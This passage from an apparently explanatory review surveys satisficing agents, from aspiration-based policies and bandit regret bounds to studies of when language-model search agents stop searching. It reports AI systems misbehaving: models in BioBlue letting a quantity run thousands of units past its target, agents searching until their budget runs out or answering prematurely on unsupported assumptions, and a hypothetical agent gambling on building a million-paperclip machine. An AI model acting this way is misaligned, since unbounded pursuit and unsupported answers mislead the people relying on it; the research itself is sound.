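If the agent orders four parts today, totals from 4 to 14 remain possible. Its target of 9–11 still fits, so the agent keeps it and has to order between five and seven tomorrow. If it orders none today, only totals from 0 to 10 remain possible, and it has to lower the target to 8–10. To compensate, it pairs this action with ordering ten today, which leaves totals from 10 to 20 and raises the target to 10–12. The agent tosses a fair coin to choose between the two, which keeps the average target at 9–11.

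Chance events also change the target. Suppose the agent orders ten parts from a supplier that delivers either all of them or none, with equal probability. The possible totals are then 10–20 if the parts arrive and 0–10 if they don't, which average out at 5–15. The middle of the target, 10, is halfway along that average range. In the version that Dima and colleagues work out, the agent then aims for the halfway point of the range it ends up in, so it will finish with about 15 parts or about 5. It could have had ten in either case, by ordering none the next day if the parts arrived or ten if they didn't.

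The guarantee therefore covers only the average, and only if the agent's model of the world is correct. An acceptable average still allows extreme behaviour. An agent told to make about ten paperclips can't simply build a machine that makes a million, because that would overshoot the target. But it could build the machine with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and otherwise make nothing, and the average would still be ten. Only the way the agent picks among the actions that satisfy its target could rule this out.

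An agent starts out as a satisficer if the top of its target range is the most it could possibly achieve. Even then, the range can shrink as the agent passes it along, so that the top of later ranges falls below that maximum.

### Using the freedom to pick milder actions

A maximiser usually has only one best policy, but an agent that only has to meet a target range can choose among many. Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to favour safer actions, such as those that make the agent's results less variable or that resemble what people do in similar tasks.

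They also suggest measuring an agent's disordering potential, which is how unpredictable it could make the future, whether by malfunctioning or on purpose. If each action has only one possible outcome, this is the natural logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. A position with ten possible futures scores 2.3, and one with 1,000 scores 6.9. An agent that favours low scores prefers positions from which it can reach fewer futures, which is roughly the opposite of the tendency Turner described.

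Dima and colleagues advise against simply minimising such a measure, because a safety measure can be wrong, just as a utility function can. Their agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × score), where β sets how much the score counts. With β = 0, the agent would ignore the score. With β = 1, it would pick the position with ten futures 100 times as often as the one with 1,000.

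For the doubtful part in the workshop, an engineer could set two targets, such as at least 95% accuracy and an average of no more than five tests. Stopping at a lead of three meets both, with 98.5% accuracy and an average of 4.8 tests. If the limit were an average of three tests, the agent could not meet both targets, because even the best mixture of stopping points takes about 3.3 tests on average to reach 95% accuracy. The agent would calculate this before running any tests. A limit on tests is better than an upper limit on accuracy, which could require the agent to give wrong answers on purpose.

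Dima and colleagues also list expected information gain as something the agent could favour, in case its model of the world is imperfect. An agent that did so would tend to use its whole allowance of tests, but its testing would still be limited.

There is little evidence yet on how well any of this works. The experiments by Dima and colleagues measured how much computation was needed, but did not test safety. In random environments with two actions per step, the computation needed to find suitable starting policies seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities in the target. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023), an early attempt to have agents learn such behaviour by trial and error, reported promising results in simple choice problems but not in more complex ones.

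### Language models with bounded goals

Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents have limits built into the program that chooses their actions. People usually give language models their limits in words, which the models may not follow.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that, as it generates answers, optimises one main objective and requires the others only to reach acceptable thresholds. This is only partly satisficing, since the main objective has no upper limit. Whether it reduces the harm from optimising an imperfect score remains an open question.

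*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep to a bounded goal over a long task. In one test, the model had to keep a quantity near a target for 100 steps while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step, the model chose how much to add and got one point per unit added. When the quantity was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of distance. Another version had two such quantities, each with its own target and scores.

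Pihlakas and Kuriakose ran each test ten times on Claude 3.5 Haiku and ten times on GPT-4o mini. Both models mostly succeeded with a single quantity, but with two they often did well at first and then let one rise far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second whether or not it was below target, leaving it 227 units too high at the end. In another, it added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and was adding 325 at a time by the end, when the second quantity was almost 11,000 units above its target.

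The models had similar trouble in a test with two goals, where they had ten units to allocate at each step. Both goals brought diminishing returns, so the sensible policy was to split the units between the goals every time. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by splitting them, but from step 11 it gave all ten to the first goal, and the final totals were 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that they needed to balance the goals improved the results but didn't prevent such failures.

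Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these failures resemble runaway optimisation, but the model that added 325 units at a time wasn't maximising the scores it received. On the second-to-last step it earned 325 points for adding units and lost nearly 110,000 for being far above the target. Its regular increases of five look more like a model continuing its own pattern, which is one of the explanations they consider. The result could be as bad either way for a person relying on the system, but the remedies would differ, because a cap on the utility function wouldn't help a model that wasn't responding to its scores.

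The study shows that such failures happen but not how often, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified them by reading the logs and give no overall counts. Both models they tested are small and date from 2024. None of the tests involved gathering evidence. If the pattern carried over to such tasks, a search agent might keep searching mainly because its last twenty actions were searches, regardless of its instructions about when to stop.

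*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite behaviour in newer models. The study compared how people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose which goals to pursue while they learned a task. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or did surprisingly badly. The models weren't given a bounded goal, so the study doesn't test whether they would respect one, but it suggests that a language model left to choose for itself may settle too early as well as carry on too long.

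## Learning by trial until a reward target is met

The multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, is the setting in which researchers have most closely studied when a learner should settle. An agent has several actions with unknown average rewards and picks one at a time. Each trial earns a reward and is the agent's only way to learn about that action. In the tests for counterfeits, by contrast, the agent could learn about a part before deciding what to do with it.

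Suppose the workshop buys parts one at a time from three suppliers. A part that works is worth 1 and a dud is worth 0. In the long run 50% of the first supplier's parts work, 70% of the second's and 90% of the third's, but the workshop doesn't know this. A maximiser tries to find the third supplier, while a satisficer with a target average of 0.6 accepts either the second or the third.

### Two ways to count a loss

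Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, define two kinds of regret. Let μₜ be the average reward of the action taken on trial t, μ* the best average available, and S the target. Over T trials, the expected values of these sums are

ordinary regret = Σ (μ* − μₜ)

satisficing regret = Σ max(S − μₜ, 0).

| Supplier's average | Ordinary regret per trial | Satisficing regret per trial |
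|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that settles on the 0.7 supplier therefore has no further satisficing regret, but its ordinary regret grows by 0.2 with every order.

Under the second measure, a good trial can't make up for a bad one. If the workshop alternates between the 0.9 and 0.5 suppliers, it averages 0.7, which is above its target, but its satisficing regret still grows by an average of 0.05 per trial. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) gives this as a reason why an algorithm with low ordinary regret can still do badly by a satisficer's standard.

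### Why a maximiser keeps trying the others

A common maximising method, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest total. The bonus is roughly √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of trials so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that action. The bonus shrinks when the agent tries that action and grows slowly when the agent tries others.

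In the long run, UCB returns to the worst supplier, the 0.5 one, whenever that supplier's bonus exceeds 0.4, its gap to the best supplier. The number of orders placed with it, n, therefore stays at about 12.5 × ln t, where t is the total number of orders. Each tenfold increase in t adds about 29 orders to n.

A cleverer method could reduce that number but not stop it from growing. If the agent gave up on a supplier after a fixed number of orders, there would be a fixed chance that early bad luck had made it drop the best one, and it would then lose something on every later order. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) recall in *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* that a learner with no prior knowledge can't avoid ordinary regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of trials.

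### Three satisficing algorithms

**Policy satisficing.** Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, use this name for the most direct version of the idea.

1. If at least one action's average so far is above the target, take the action with the highest average.
2. Otherwise, pick an action at random.

**Risk-sensitive satisficing (RS).** The agent always takes the action with the highest score, where

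score = number of trials × (average so far − target).

With a target of 0.6, each working part adds 0.4 to a supplier's score and each dud subtracts 0.6. The agent explores when no supplier meets the target. If one has delivered 4 working parts out of 10 and another 2 out of 5, their scores are −2 and −1, so the agent tries the second, which it knows less about. When a supplier does meet the target, the agent chooses more cautiously. If the records are 7 out of 10 and 2 out of 2, the scores are 1 and 0.8, so the agent stays with the first, which it knows better.

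An action below the target can't keep the highest score forever. Each order from the 0.5 supplier lowers that supplier's score by 0.1 on average, so the agent eventually goes back to a supplier it had abandoned. Each order from the 0.7 supplier raises its score by 0.1 on average. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that if at least one action is above the target, RS eventually takes only actions above the target.

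**SAT-UCB.** Michel and colleagues designed this algorithm for an agent that doesn't know whether its target is reachable. After trying each action once, it follows these steps on every trial:

1. If any action's average so far reaches the target, take one of those actions.
2. If not, look for actions whose average plus bonus reaches the target, and pick one of them at random.
3. If there are none, take the action with the highest average plus bonus, as UCB would.

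### How a reachable target limits the loss

Michel and colleagues proved that if the best average is strictly above the target, SAT-UCB's expected satisficing regret never exceeds a fixed number, however long it runs. Let Δ be the distance of an unsatisfactory action below the target, and let Δ* be the distance of the best action above it. The limit is the sum, over all unsatisfactory actions, of

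Δ + 2/Δ + 7Δ/(Δ*)².

With a target of 0.6, only the 0.5 supplier is unsatisfactory, so Δ is 0.1 and Δ* is 0.3. The limit is 0.1 + 20 + 7.8, or about 28 units. Since each order from that supplier adds 0.1, the workshop will place at most about 280 such orders on average, even if it places a billion orders in total.

This is possible because the agent can compare each action with a fixed target. If the 0.5 supplier starts well and the agent settles on it, later orders will bring its average below 0.6 and expose the mistake. If the 0.9 supplier starts badly, the agent may settle on the 0.7 supplier, which does no harm by this measure. If every supplier looks worse than 0.6, the agent knows that at least one of its estimates is too low. The chance that an average is still on the wrong side of the target falls exponentially with the number of trials, so the expected total number of such mistakes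 is finite.

A maximiser has no such value, so it compares its estimates with one another. If bad luck has made the best action look poor, the other actions' results won't reveal this. Bubeck and colleagues showed that a learner can keep even its ordinary regret finite if it knows the highest average reward and a lower limit on the gap between that average and the others. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) showed that knowing the highest average alone is enough, but knowing only the size of the gap is not.

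RS also has finite ordinary regret if its target lies between the two highest average rewards, because only the best action is then satisfactory. With a target of 0.8, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's formula gives an upper bound of about 14.5 units on the workshop's total ordinary regret. They acknowledge that their proof relies on approximations, but regret stayed within the bound in their simulations. With a target of 0.6, RS could settle on the 0.7 supplier and lose an average of 0.2 per order.

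The guarantee weakens as the target approaches the best average reward. For a target of 0.89, SAT-UCB's limit on the loss is about 40,600 units. Most of that comes from one term, and Michel and colleagues don't know whether the term is necessary, so the true loss may be far smaller.

### Settling without ceasing to check

A workshop that explores until it reaches some credence threshold and then sticks with the chosen supplier for good risks a loss that grows with every order. If there is a 1% chance that it has settled on the 0.5 supplier, it can expect to lose 0.001 units on every later order, or 1,000 units over a million orders. The algorithms above avoid this because they keep updating the average of the action they have settled on and leave it if the average falls too low.

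Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, had also found finite regret, but by counting no loss once the agent is sure enough that its action meets the target. A later version of their work claimed that, without this allowance, satisficing regret must grow with the logarithm of time. Michel and colleagues traced this mistaken claim to a proof that required the agent to find every satisfactory action, when it needs only one.

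In their own simulations, with 20 actions and a target that four of them met, SAT-UCB's satisficing regret levelled off while UCB's kept growing. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) extends the result to continuous choices such as prices, where some actions fall short of the target by almost nothing. Its algorithm runs an ordinary learner for a while, picks one of the actions tried, and keeps using that action until a cautious estimate of its average reward drops below the target. *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs* (Hajiabolhassan and Ortner) extends the result to problems where each action affects the agent's later situation.

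These guarantees all assume that the averages stay the same. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) proved in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* that a single change at an unknown time is enough to make satisficing regret grow with the logarithm of the number of trials. Suppose the 0.7 supplier falls to 0.5 after 10,000 orders. An agent that averages the whole record will need another 10,000 orders before the average falls to 0.6, and will lose 1,000 units in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm also checks averages over recent trials, which brings the loss close to the minimum. A fixed limit on regret is still possible if one action always meets the target and no satisfactory action ever becomes unsatisfactory.

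### A target that no supplier can meet

If the workshop requires every part to work, the target is 1.0, and even the best supplier falls short by 0.1 per order. Satisficing regret then grows steadily whatever the agent does, so it is more useful to measure how much ordinary regret the agent adds by searching for a supplier that meets the target when none exists.

Policy satisficing does worst of the three algorithms. Once every supplier has delivered a dud, no supplier's average can reach 1.0 again, so the agent orders at random forever and earns on average 0.2 less per order than it would from the best supplier.

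RS does better, but it never settles on one supplier either. All the scores are negative and keep falling, and the agent always picks the highest, so the scores stay roughly level. The number of orders each supplier gets is then inversely proportional to its shortfall. With shortfalls of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the suppliers get about 13%, 22% and 65% of the orders, and the agent loses almost 0.1 per order compared with always using the best supplier.

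If the target can't be met, SAT-UCB reaches its third step and maximises reward as UCB does, so its ordinary regret grows only logarithmically. The target doesn't need to be changed.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, a paper from November 2026, explain why RS behaves this way. They show that its choices are the same as those of an agent that estimates each action's value as

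(1 − share) × target + share × average so far,

where "share" is the fraction of all trials spent on that action. If an agent with a target of 0.6 spends half of its first 100 trials on an action that averages 0.2, the estimate is 0.4. If it then leaves that action alone until trial 1,000, the estimate rises to 0.58, although the agent has learned nothing new about it. Shinriki and colleagues call this "pseudo-forgetting". It does no harm when another action is above the target, because the estimate never rises past the target. When none is, the neglected actions eventually look better than the one in use, and the agent goes back to them.

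They tested this on problems with eight actions whose success rates were drawn at random, averaging 1,000 runs. With a target of 1.0, the ordinary regret of standard RS grew in a straight line. They then let the agent lower its target from experience, which gives a definite rule for the falling aspiration level that Simon left vague. On each trial, the agent does the following:

1. It finds the action with the highest average so far, m.
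2. For every other action, with average r after n trials, it calculates w = e^(−nD). Here D measures how badly a success rate of m would explain that action's results, so w is close to 0 when the evidence against the action is strong.
3. It calculates m + (m − r) × w/(1 − w) for each of these actions and takes the largest result as its new target, unless the original target is lower.

Suppose the best supplier has a 90% record, the worst can clearly be ruled out, and the middle one has delivered 7 working parts out of 10. The target falls from 1.0 to about 0.955. If the middle supplier's record reaches 21 out of 30, the target falls further, to about 0.902. RS would then favour the best supplier over the middle one by about 100 to 1, instead of 3 to 1.

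With this adjustment, RS had lower regret than SAT-UCB+, a variant of SAT-UCB that skips the random exploration in the second step. The result is encouraging, but neither method has a proven upper limit on its regret, and the tests covered only actions that succeed or fail with fixed probabilities.

Lowering the target also isn't always right. Shinriki and colleagues accept that an agent that cares only about meeting its target can reasonably keep exploring. If the workshop needs brake parts that never fail, it should probably look for a fourth supplier.

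### When the best action would take too long to find

A reachable target helps most when there are too many actions to try. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) imagine a huge number of actions, each with a fixed reward equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One trial reveals an action's reward exactly. With a million actions, an agent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of having tried the best one after 1,000 trials. But on average, it needs about 20 trials to find one worth at least 0.95, whether there are a million actions or a billion.

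Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best, does badly here. Some untried action is almost certainly better than any found so far, so the agent keeps trying new ones and earns an average reward of 0.5. Russo and Van Roy's "satisficing Thompson sampling" instead picks each action with the probability that it is the first one that is good enough.

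The comparison between Thompson sampling and its satisficing version gives later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a factor α for each step of delay. With unlimited actions, Thompson sampling's regret is 1/(2(1 − α)), while the satisficing version can keep it below 1/√(1 − α). If α is 0.99, Thompson sampling's regret is 50 and the satisficing version's limit is 10. If α is 0.9999, the figures are 5,000 and 100. Satisficing helps more when α is closer to 1, because later rewards from the action the agent settles on count for more.

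An agent that settles for a good enough action also has less to learn. Identifying the best of a million actions takes about 20 bits of information, and identifying the best of a billion takes about 30. Identifying the first action within 0.05 of the top takes fewer than 6 bits in either case.

The designer still has to know what counts as good enough, which is easy when rewards run evenly from 0 to 1 and hard in most real problems. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent work out its own target action and revise it as it learns. The agent looks for the target that minimises

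bits needed to identify it + β × expected squared shortfall from the best action.

The designer chooses only β. With β near zero, the agent seeks no information and acts at random. With a very large β, it becomes an ordinary Thompson sampler. Because β sets the trade-off between information and reward, this agent is closer to a maximiser that accounts for how much it must learn than to a satisficer with a fixed reward target.

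In simulations with as many as 250 actions, the agent settled quickly on a mediocre action when β was low and took longer to reach a better one when β was higher. With some values of β, it reached the best action sooner than Thompson sampling did. Arumugam and Van Roy argue that this happens because a tolerance smaller than the gap between the two best actions still rules out every action but the best, while leaving the agent less to learn.

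## When current AI search agents stop looking

The bandit algorithms settle or keep exploring according to rules their designers wrote. A search agent, which is a language model that issues queries, reads the results and decides when to answer, usually has no such rule. Its stopping point comes from training, so researchers have to infer from its behaviour what makes it stop.

Success rates alone don't reveal how an agent decides when to stop searching. An agent that always answers at its sixth step, one that waits for the deadline and one that weighs its evidence can all get the same share of questions right. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to tell them apart.

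### A search tool that stops working

The agents answered questions that each required two facts. Every question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held those facts. An agent could search for a paragraph, look up a keyword in it or give its answer, and could take at most eight of these actions. The basic instructions didn't mention this limit or explain that an unanswered question would count as wrong.

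To simulate a broken tool, Zhang and colleagues replaced search results with paragraphs from other questions. They compared six situations, in which the tool worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or broke down from the third result onwards. An agent that gave up at the first useless result would miss answers that a few more searches would have found, but never giving up would waste all its searches when the tool failed throughout.

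After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model whether the last result was useful or useless. The reply was kept out of the original conversation, so it couldn't affect what the agent did next. The models called the broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Four of the models called a paragraph with a needed fact useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, so most of the models weren't just calling everything useless.

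Yet most of the agents seldom stopped searching after making that judgment. Qwen3-8B judged five results in a row useless on 292 of the 300 questions where the tool never worked, but then answered only one of those 292. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 such questions, and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. In nearly all the other cases, these agents searched until they ran out of actions.

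Claude Haiku 4.5 could have answered many of these questions from memory. When the researchers made it answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114 of the 284, or 40%.

This scoring doesn't penalise guessing, because a wrong answer and a missing answer both score zero. If a wrong answer lost as much as a right one gained, the threshold L/(L + G) would be 50%. An agent that answered all 284 questions would then gain 114 points and lose 170, so it would do better to leave them all unanswered unless it could tell which of its answers were likely to be right. The result therefore shows that the agent wasted searches and missed points it could have gained by guessing, but not that it should always answer from memory when a tool fails.

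An agent might also keep searching because it expects the next search to work. The researchers asked copies of three smaller models to estimate their chances of success if they kept searching and if they answered immediately. The models erred in different directions, and their estimates hardly affected what they did. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B's estimates favoured answering, but it answered at only 32 of them.

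### Comparing histories at the same step

Zhang and colleagues compared different histories at the same step because an agent may become more likely to answer as the steps go by. It could therefore answer more often after five useless results than after two without counting them.

Suppose searches A and B have each returned four results. In search A, the agent judged all four useless. In search B, it judged only the second useful, so its current streak of useless results is two. An agent that decides when to stop only by how many results it has seen is equally likely to answer in both cases. It is more likely to answer in search A if it stops in response to a streak of useless results. The researchers subtracted the probability of answering in cases like B from the probability in cases like A, using decisions after three to six results.

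For the four open models (those whose weights anyone can download), the difference was slightly negative, between −0.02 and −0.11. It was at least +0.33 when a five-in-a-row rule replaced their own decision.

A negative difference could mean that the agents sensibly answered once they had found something useful. To check this, the researchers separated the two influences statistically. For the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each further useless result had almost no effect, lowering the probability of answering by 0.01 to 0.02.

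Zhang and colleagues defined this measure after seeing some of their results, which is a reason for caution. But they then wrote down nineteen predictions, ran the experiment on 300 new questions, and found that all nineteen were correct. The pattern also held when the tool failed in a more realistic way, by returning paragraphs that were on topic but didn't help. The models judged 84–97% of these paragraphs useless, and after five in a row they answered 2–23% of questions.

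### What more information changed

The agents might have kept searching because they didn't know the rules of the task, so the researchers added information to the prompt piece by piece.

Allowing models to answer from memory barely changed how two of the small models behaved, but it made Qwen3-8B answer too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real results.

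The researchers next told the agents about the limit of eight actions, added a countdown, and explained that an unanswered question would count as wrong. The small models then answered more often, but mostly with their last action. A maximiser that knew the deadline and faced no penalty for searching might do the same, since it would lose nothing by waiting. Doubling the limit showed how much the deadline controlled when the small models answered. The table gives results for a tool that never works.

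| Agent, told its budget | Searches and lookups with 8 actions | Searches and lookups with 16 actions | Right answers with 8 actions | Right answers with 16 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.8 | 13.4 | 9% | 9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 | 14.4 | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 12.0 | 20% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6 | 6.7 | 33% | 35% |

The three small models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They used about twice as many searches but got no more questions right. Qwen3-32B typically answered only one action later, but it still made 46% more searches for no clear gain.

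A penalty for each search should change a maximiser's behaviour. The agents were told that a right answer would earn one point and that each search or lookup would deduct 0.05. After five useless results, an agent limited to eight actions can make two more searches before it has to answer. Those searches would deduct 0.1 points, so they are worth making only if they raise the chance of a right answer by at least ten percentage points. In this experiment, a tool that had failed five times in a row never recovered, though the agents couldn't have known that. Even with the penalty, the small models didn't answer until they had to.

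Claude Haiku 4.5 responded much more strongly to the price. On 200 questions, its average success across the six situations rose from 52% to 66%, although some of the gain may have come from a fix for formatting errors that its earlier runs lacked. With the price, it answered almost every question, typically at the seventh action. But it did not respond to the tool's failures, since it was no more likely to answer at a given step when the tool had failed from the start than when it had failed later.

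Instructing the models in the prompt to stop and answer after five useless results in a row also had a weak effect. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed this rule in part, with differences of +0.09 and +0.08 on the same-step comparison, against +0.37 and +0.33 when the rule was compulsory. The other two open models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the instruction in part. The three small models didn't use the number of useless results to decide when to stop, even when the researchers showed them a running count at every step.

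### Enforcing five in a row

The remedy that worked took the decision to stop searching away from the model and gave it to the harness, the software that runs the model's tools and can limit its next actions. Once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed the search and lookup actions, so the agent could only answer.

| Agent | Right answers when the tool never works, unaided | The same, with the enforced rule | Average over six situations, unaided | The same, with the enforced rule |
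|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 19% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 14% | 26% | 33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 15% | 45% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 38% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (100 questions) | 40% | 51% | 63% | 65% |

The rule also freed the stopping point from the deadline. With twice the budget, three of the four open models still typically answered at the sixth action, straight after the fifth useless result. (Qwen2.5-7B often answered after a single useless result, before the rule could apply.)

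This worked about as well when a crude program made the judgments instead of the agents, calling a result useless if it shared few words with the question. The agents lacked a step that turned the count into a decision. *HESP* (2026) reports a similar result for models that investigate security alerts. One small model completed under 10% of its cases on its own, but more than two-thirds when a separate controller could end the investigation.

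A limit of five suits this experiment because the slowest tool recovered after three failures. When Zhang and colleagues made the tool recover after five, the rule stopped the agents just before the tool recovered. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41% to 20%, and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%. A fixed count therefore has the same weakness as a fixed credence threshold.

### The partial exception and the size of the models

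Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose unaided stopping partly followed the evidence. With a tool that never worked, it answered 69 of 100 questions. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had started failing at the third result. Even so, on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect, the unaided agent ran out of actions. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and 100 questions is a small sample.

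Four of the seven agents have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none was among the strongest models when the study appeared. Zhang and colleagues used two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol, only to label the agents' written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5's result suggests that stronger models may do better, but Qwen3-32B still had the problem despite its larger size.

Longer reasoning largely stopped Qwen3-32B from searching without ever answering, but led it to answer too early instead. When the tool never worked, the model answered 97% of questions in its thinking mode, compared with 11% in its ordinary mode. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model in thinking mode answered 47% of questions before seeing a real result. Search-R1, an agent trained specifically to search, showed both faults when the tool never worked. It answered 27% of questions after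 one or two searches, and on 45% it searched until it ran out of actions.

### Searching that stops helping

A working tool can also lead an agent to search too much. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave nine models 1,188 questions, about half of which had no proper answer. Some of the unanswerable questions were about the future, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out essential information, such as whether a user asking for the capital of Georgia means the country or the state. The right response to such questions is to abstain, for instance by saying that nobody knows or asking what the user means.

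With a search tool, the models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5%. But they abstained correctly on 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. Averaged over the two halves, search raised the share of correct responses by about three percentage points and doubled the computation needed for each one.

More than half of the average decline in correct abstention came from Hermes3-3B, a very small model that dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. For the other eight models, correct abstention fell only from about 53% to 50%. The gain in accuracy was much more consistent across models.

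Xie and colleagues also varied how many searches OpenAI's o4-mini could make, from none to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and levelled off at around seven searches, but its rate of correct abstention kept falling as the limit rose. More reasoning effort had a similar but much smaller effect. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6% and correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, while each correct response took nearly three times as much computation.

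Agents search longer on harder questions and waste even more of their searches. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents in which people had marked the relevant ones. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches found no new relevant document. Unsuccessful runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, typically made 14 searches and got 74.1% of the questions right, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, typically made 33 and got 38.0% right.

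Failure to find the answer gives an agent a reason to keep looking, so a link between long searches and wrong answers doesn't show that the searching caused the errors. Between 48% and 64% of the unsuccessful runs never retrieved a document that contained the answer. Liu, Mao and colleagues describe these long runs as "rational continuation under failed retrieval", and recommend better queries for them more than earlier stopping. The case for stopping is stronger after an agent has found a document with the answer, because 58–74% of searches from then on added nothing new.

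### Answers that come too early

On the same task, some models search too much and others stop too soon. *AgentHop* (2026) tested 19 models on questions that require following citations from one scientific paper to another. On 61–89% of single-paper questions, Gemini-3 Flash and four other models kept reading after they had found the paper they needed, though some of that reading may have been sensible checking. GPT-5.3 codex and GPT-5.4 tended to submit an answer at once, and 34–44% of their wrong answers on two-paper questions were premature. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always took a separate step to think before submitting an answer.

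The largest count of premature answers comes from *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which applied a benchmark called SeekBench to 28,493 recorded runs. At each step, a grading model judged whether the evidence so far was both clear and sufficient to answer the question. An ordinary model with 7 billion parameters answered without ever having such evidence in 63.1% of runs. Agents trained to search by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did so in 35.3%.

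*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites SeekBench as finding that search agents trained this way answered too early in 76.5% of runs, which is higher than the 35.3% in Shao and colleagues' own results. The two numbers probably count different things. The 35.3% is safer to rely on because it is clearly defined in those results.

The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, but only 8.4% of the time when they answered prematurely, without it. The second figure is far below the 40% that Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved from memory, partly because Shao and colleagues had removed questions that the agents could answer without searching. Whether an agent should answer without evidence therefore depends on how much it already knows.

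Training reduced premature answers, but the share of runs in which an agent had good evidence and still gave no answer rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. An agent that becomes more reluctant to answer will answer prematurely less often, but it will also withhold more well-supported answers unless it gets better at recognising good evidence.

In *HALT* (2026), a separate model checked whether search agents had found evidence on every part of a question. An agent with 7 billion parameters stopped before passing this check on 51%, 64% and 79% of questions in three datasets. The checker was itself small, so it may have missed some evidence the agent had found.

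Newer and larger models stop too soon as well, at least in long tasks without a single short answer. Liu and colleagues asked seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8 Max, to update the documentation of real software after a change. They examined 1,267 attempts. In 30.1%, the agent stopped looking after it found the first plausible page to edit, although the change affected other pages. In 33.1%, it missed the decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. (Two of the study's authors work for a company that builds documentation agents.)

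*Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an agent that does scientific modelling. It tended to settle on the first mechanism that looked defensible and write its report after one shallow pass. A prompt paragraph encouraging it to borrow ideas from other fields led it to combine more mechanisms, but it still stopped after one pass.

### One false document

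Stopping early is most dangerous when the first plausible answer is false. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested this with 100 tasks in which no single true document stated the answer. One task asked which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent had to combine a supplier directory, certificate records and shipping records to find the answer. A second set of records led to the same answer. The researchers then added one short trade review that named the wrong supplier.

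With that single false document in the collection, the accuracy of four capable models fell by 66 to 88 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from 96% to 26%, GPT-5.4 from 82% to 16%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 89% to 1%. Most of the new errors repeated the false document's answer.

The true records were still available, and GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one of them in every task. But its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and it retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 tasks, down from 45. It behaved as if it stopped searching once its credence passed a threshold, and as if one confident claim was enough to raise its credence that far.

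A simple model in *DRNOISE* shows how quickly this risk grows. Suppose an agent needs m more successful searches to refute a false claim and has a probability s of stopping before each one. The chance that it stops too soon and accepts the claim is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

If s is 30% and the agent needs three more searches, it accepts the false claim 66% of the time. A larger budget makes no difference, because the agent stops before using it up.

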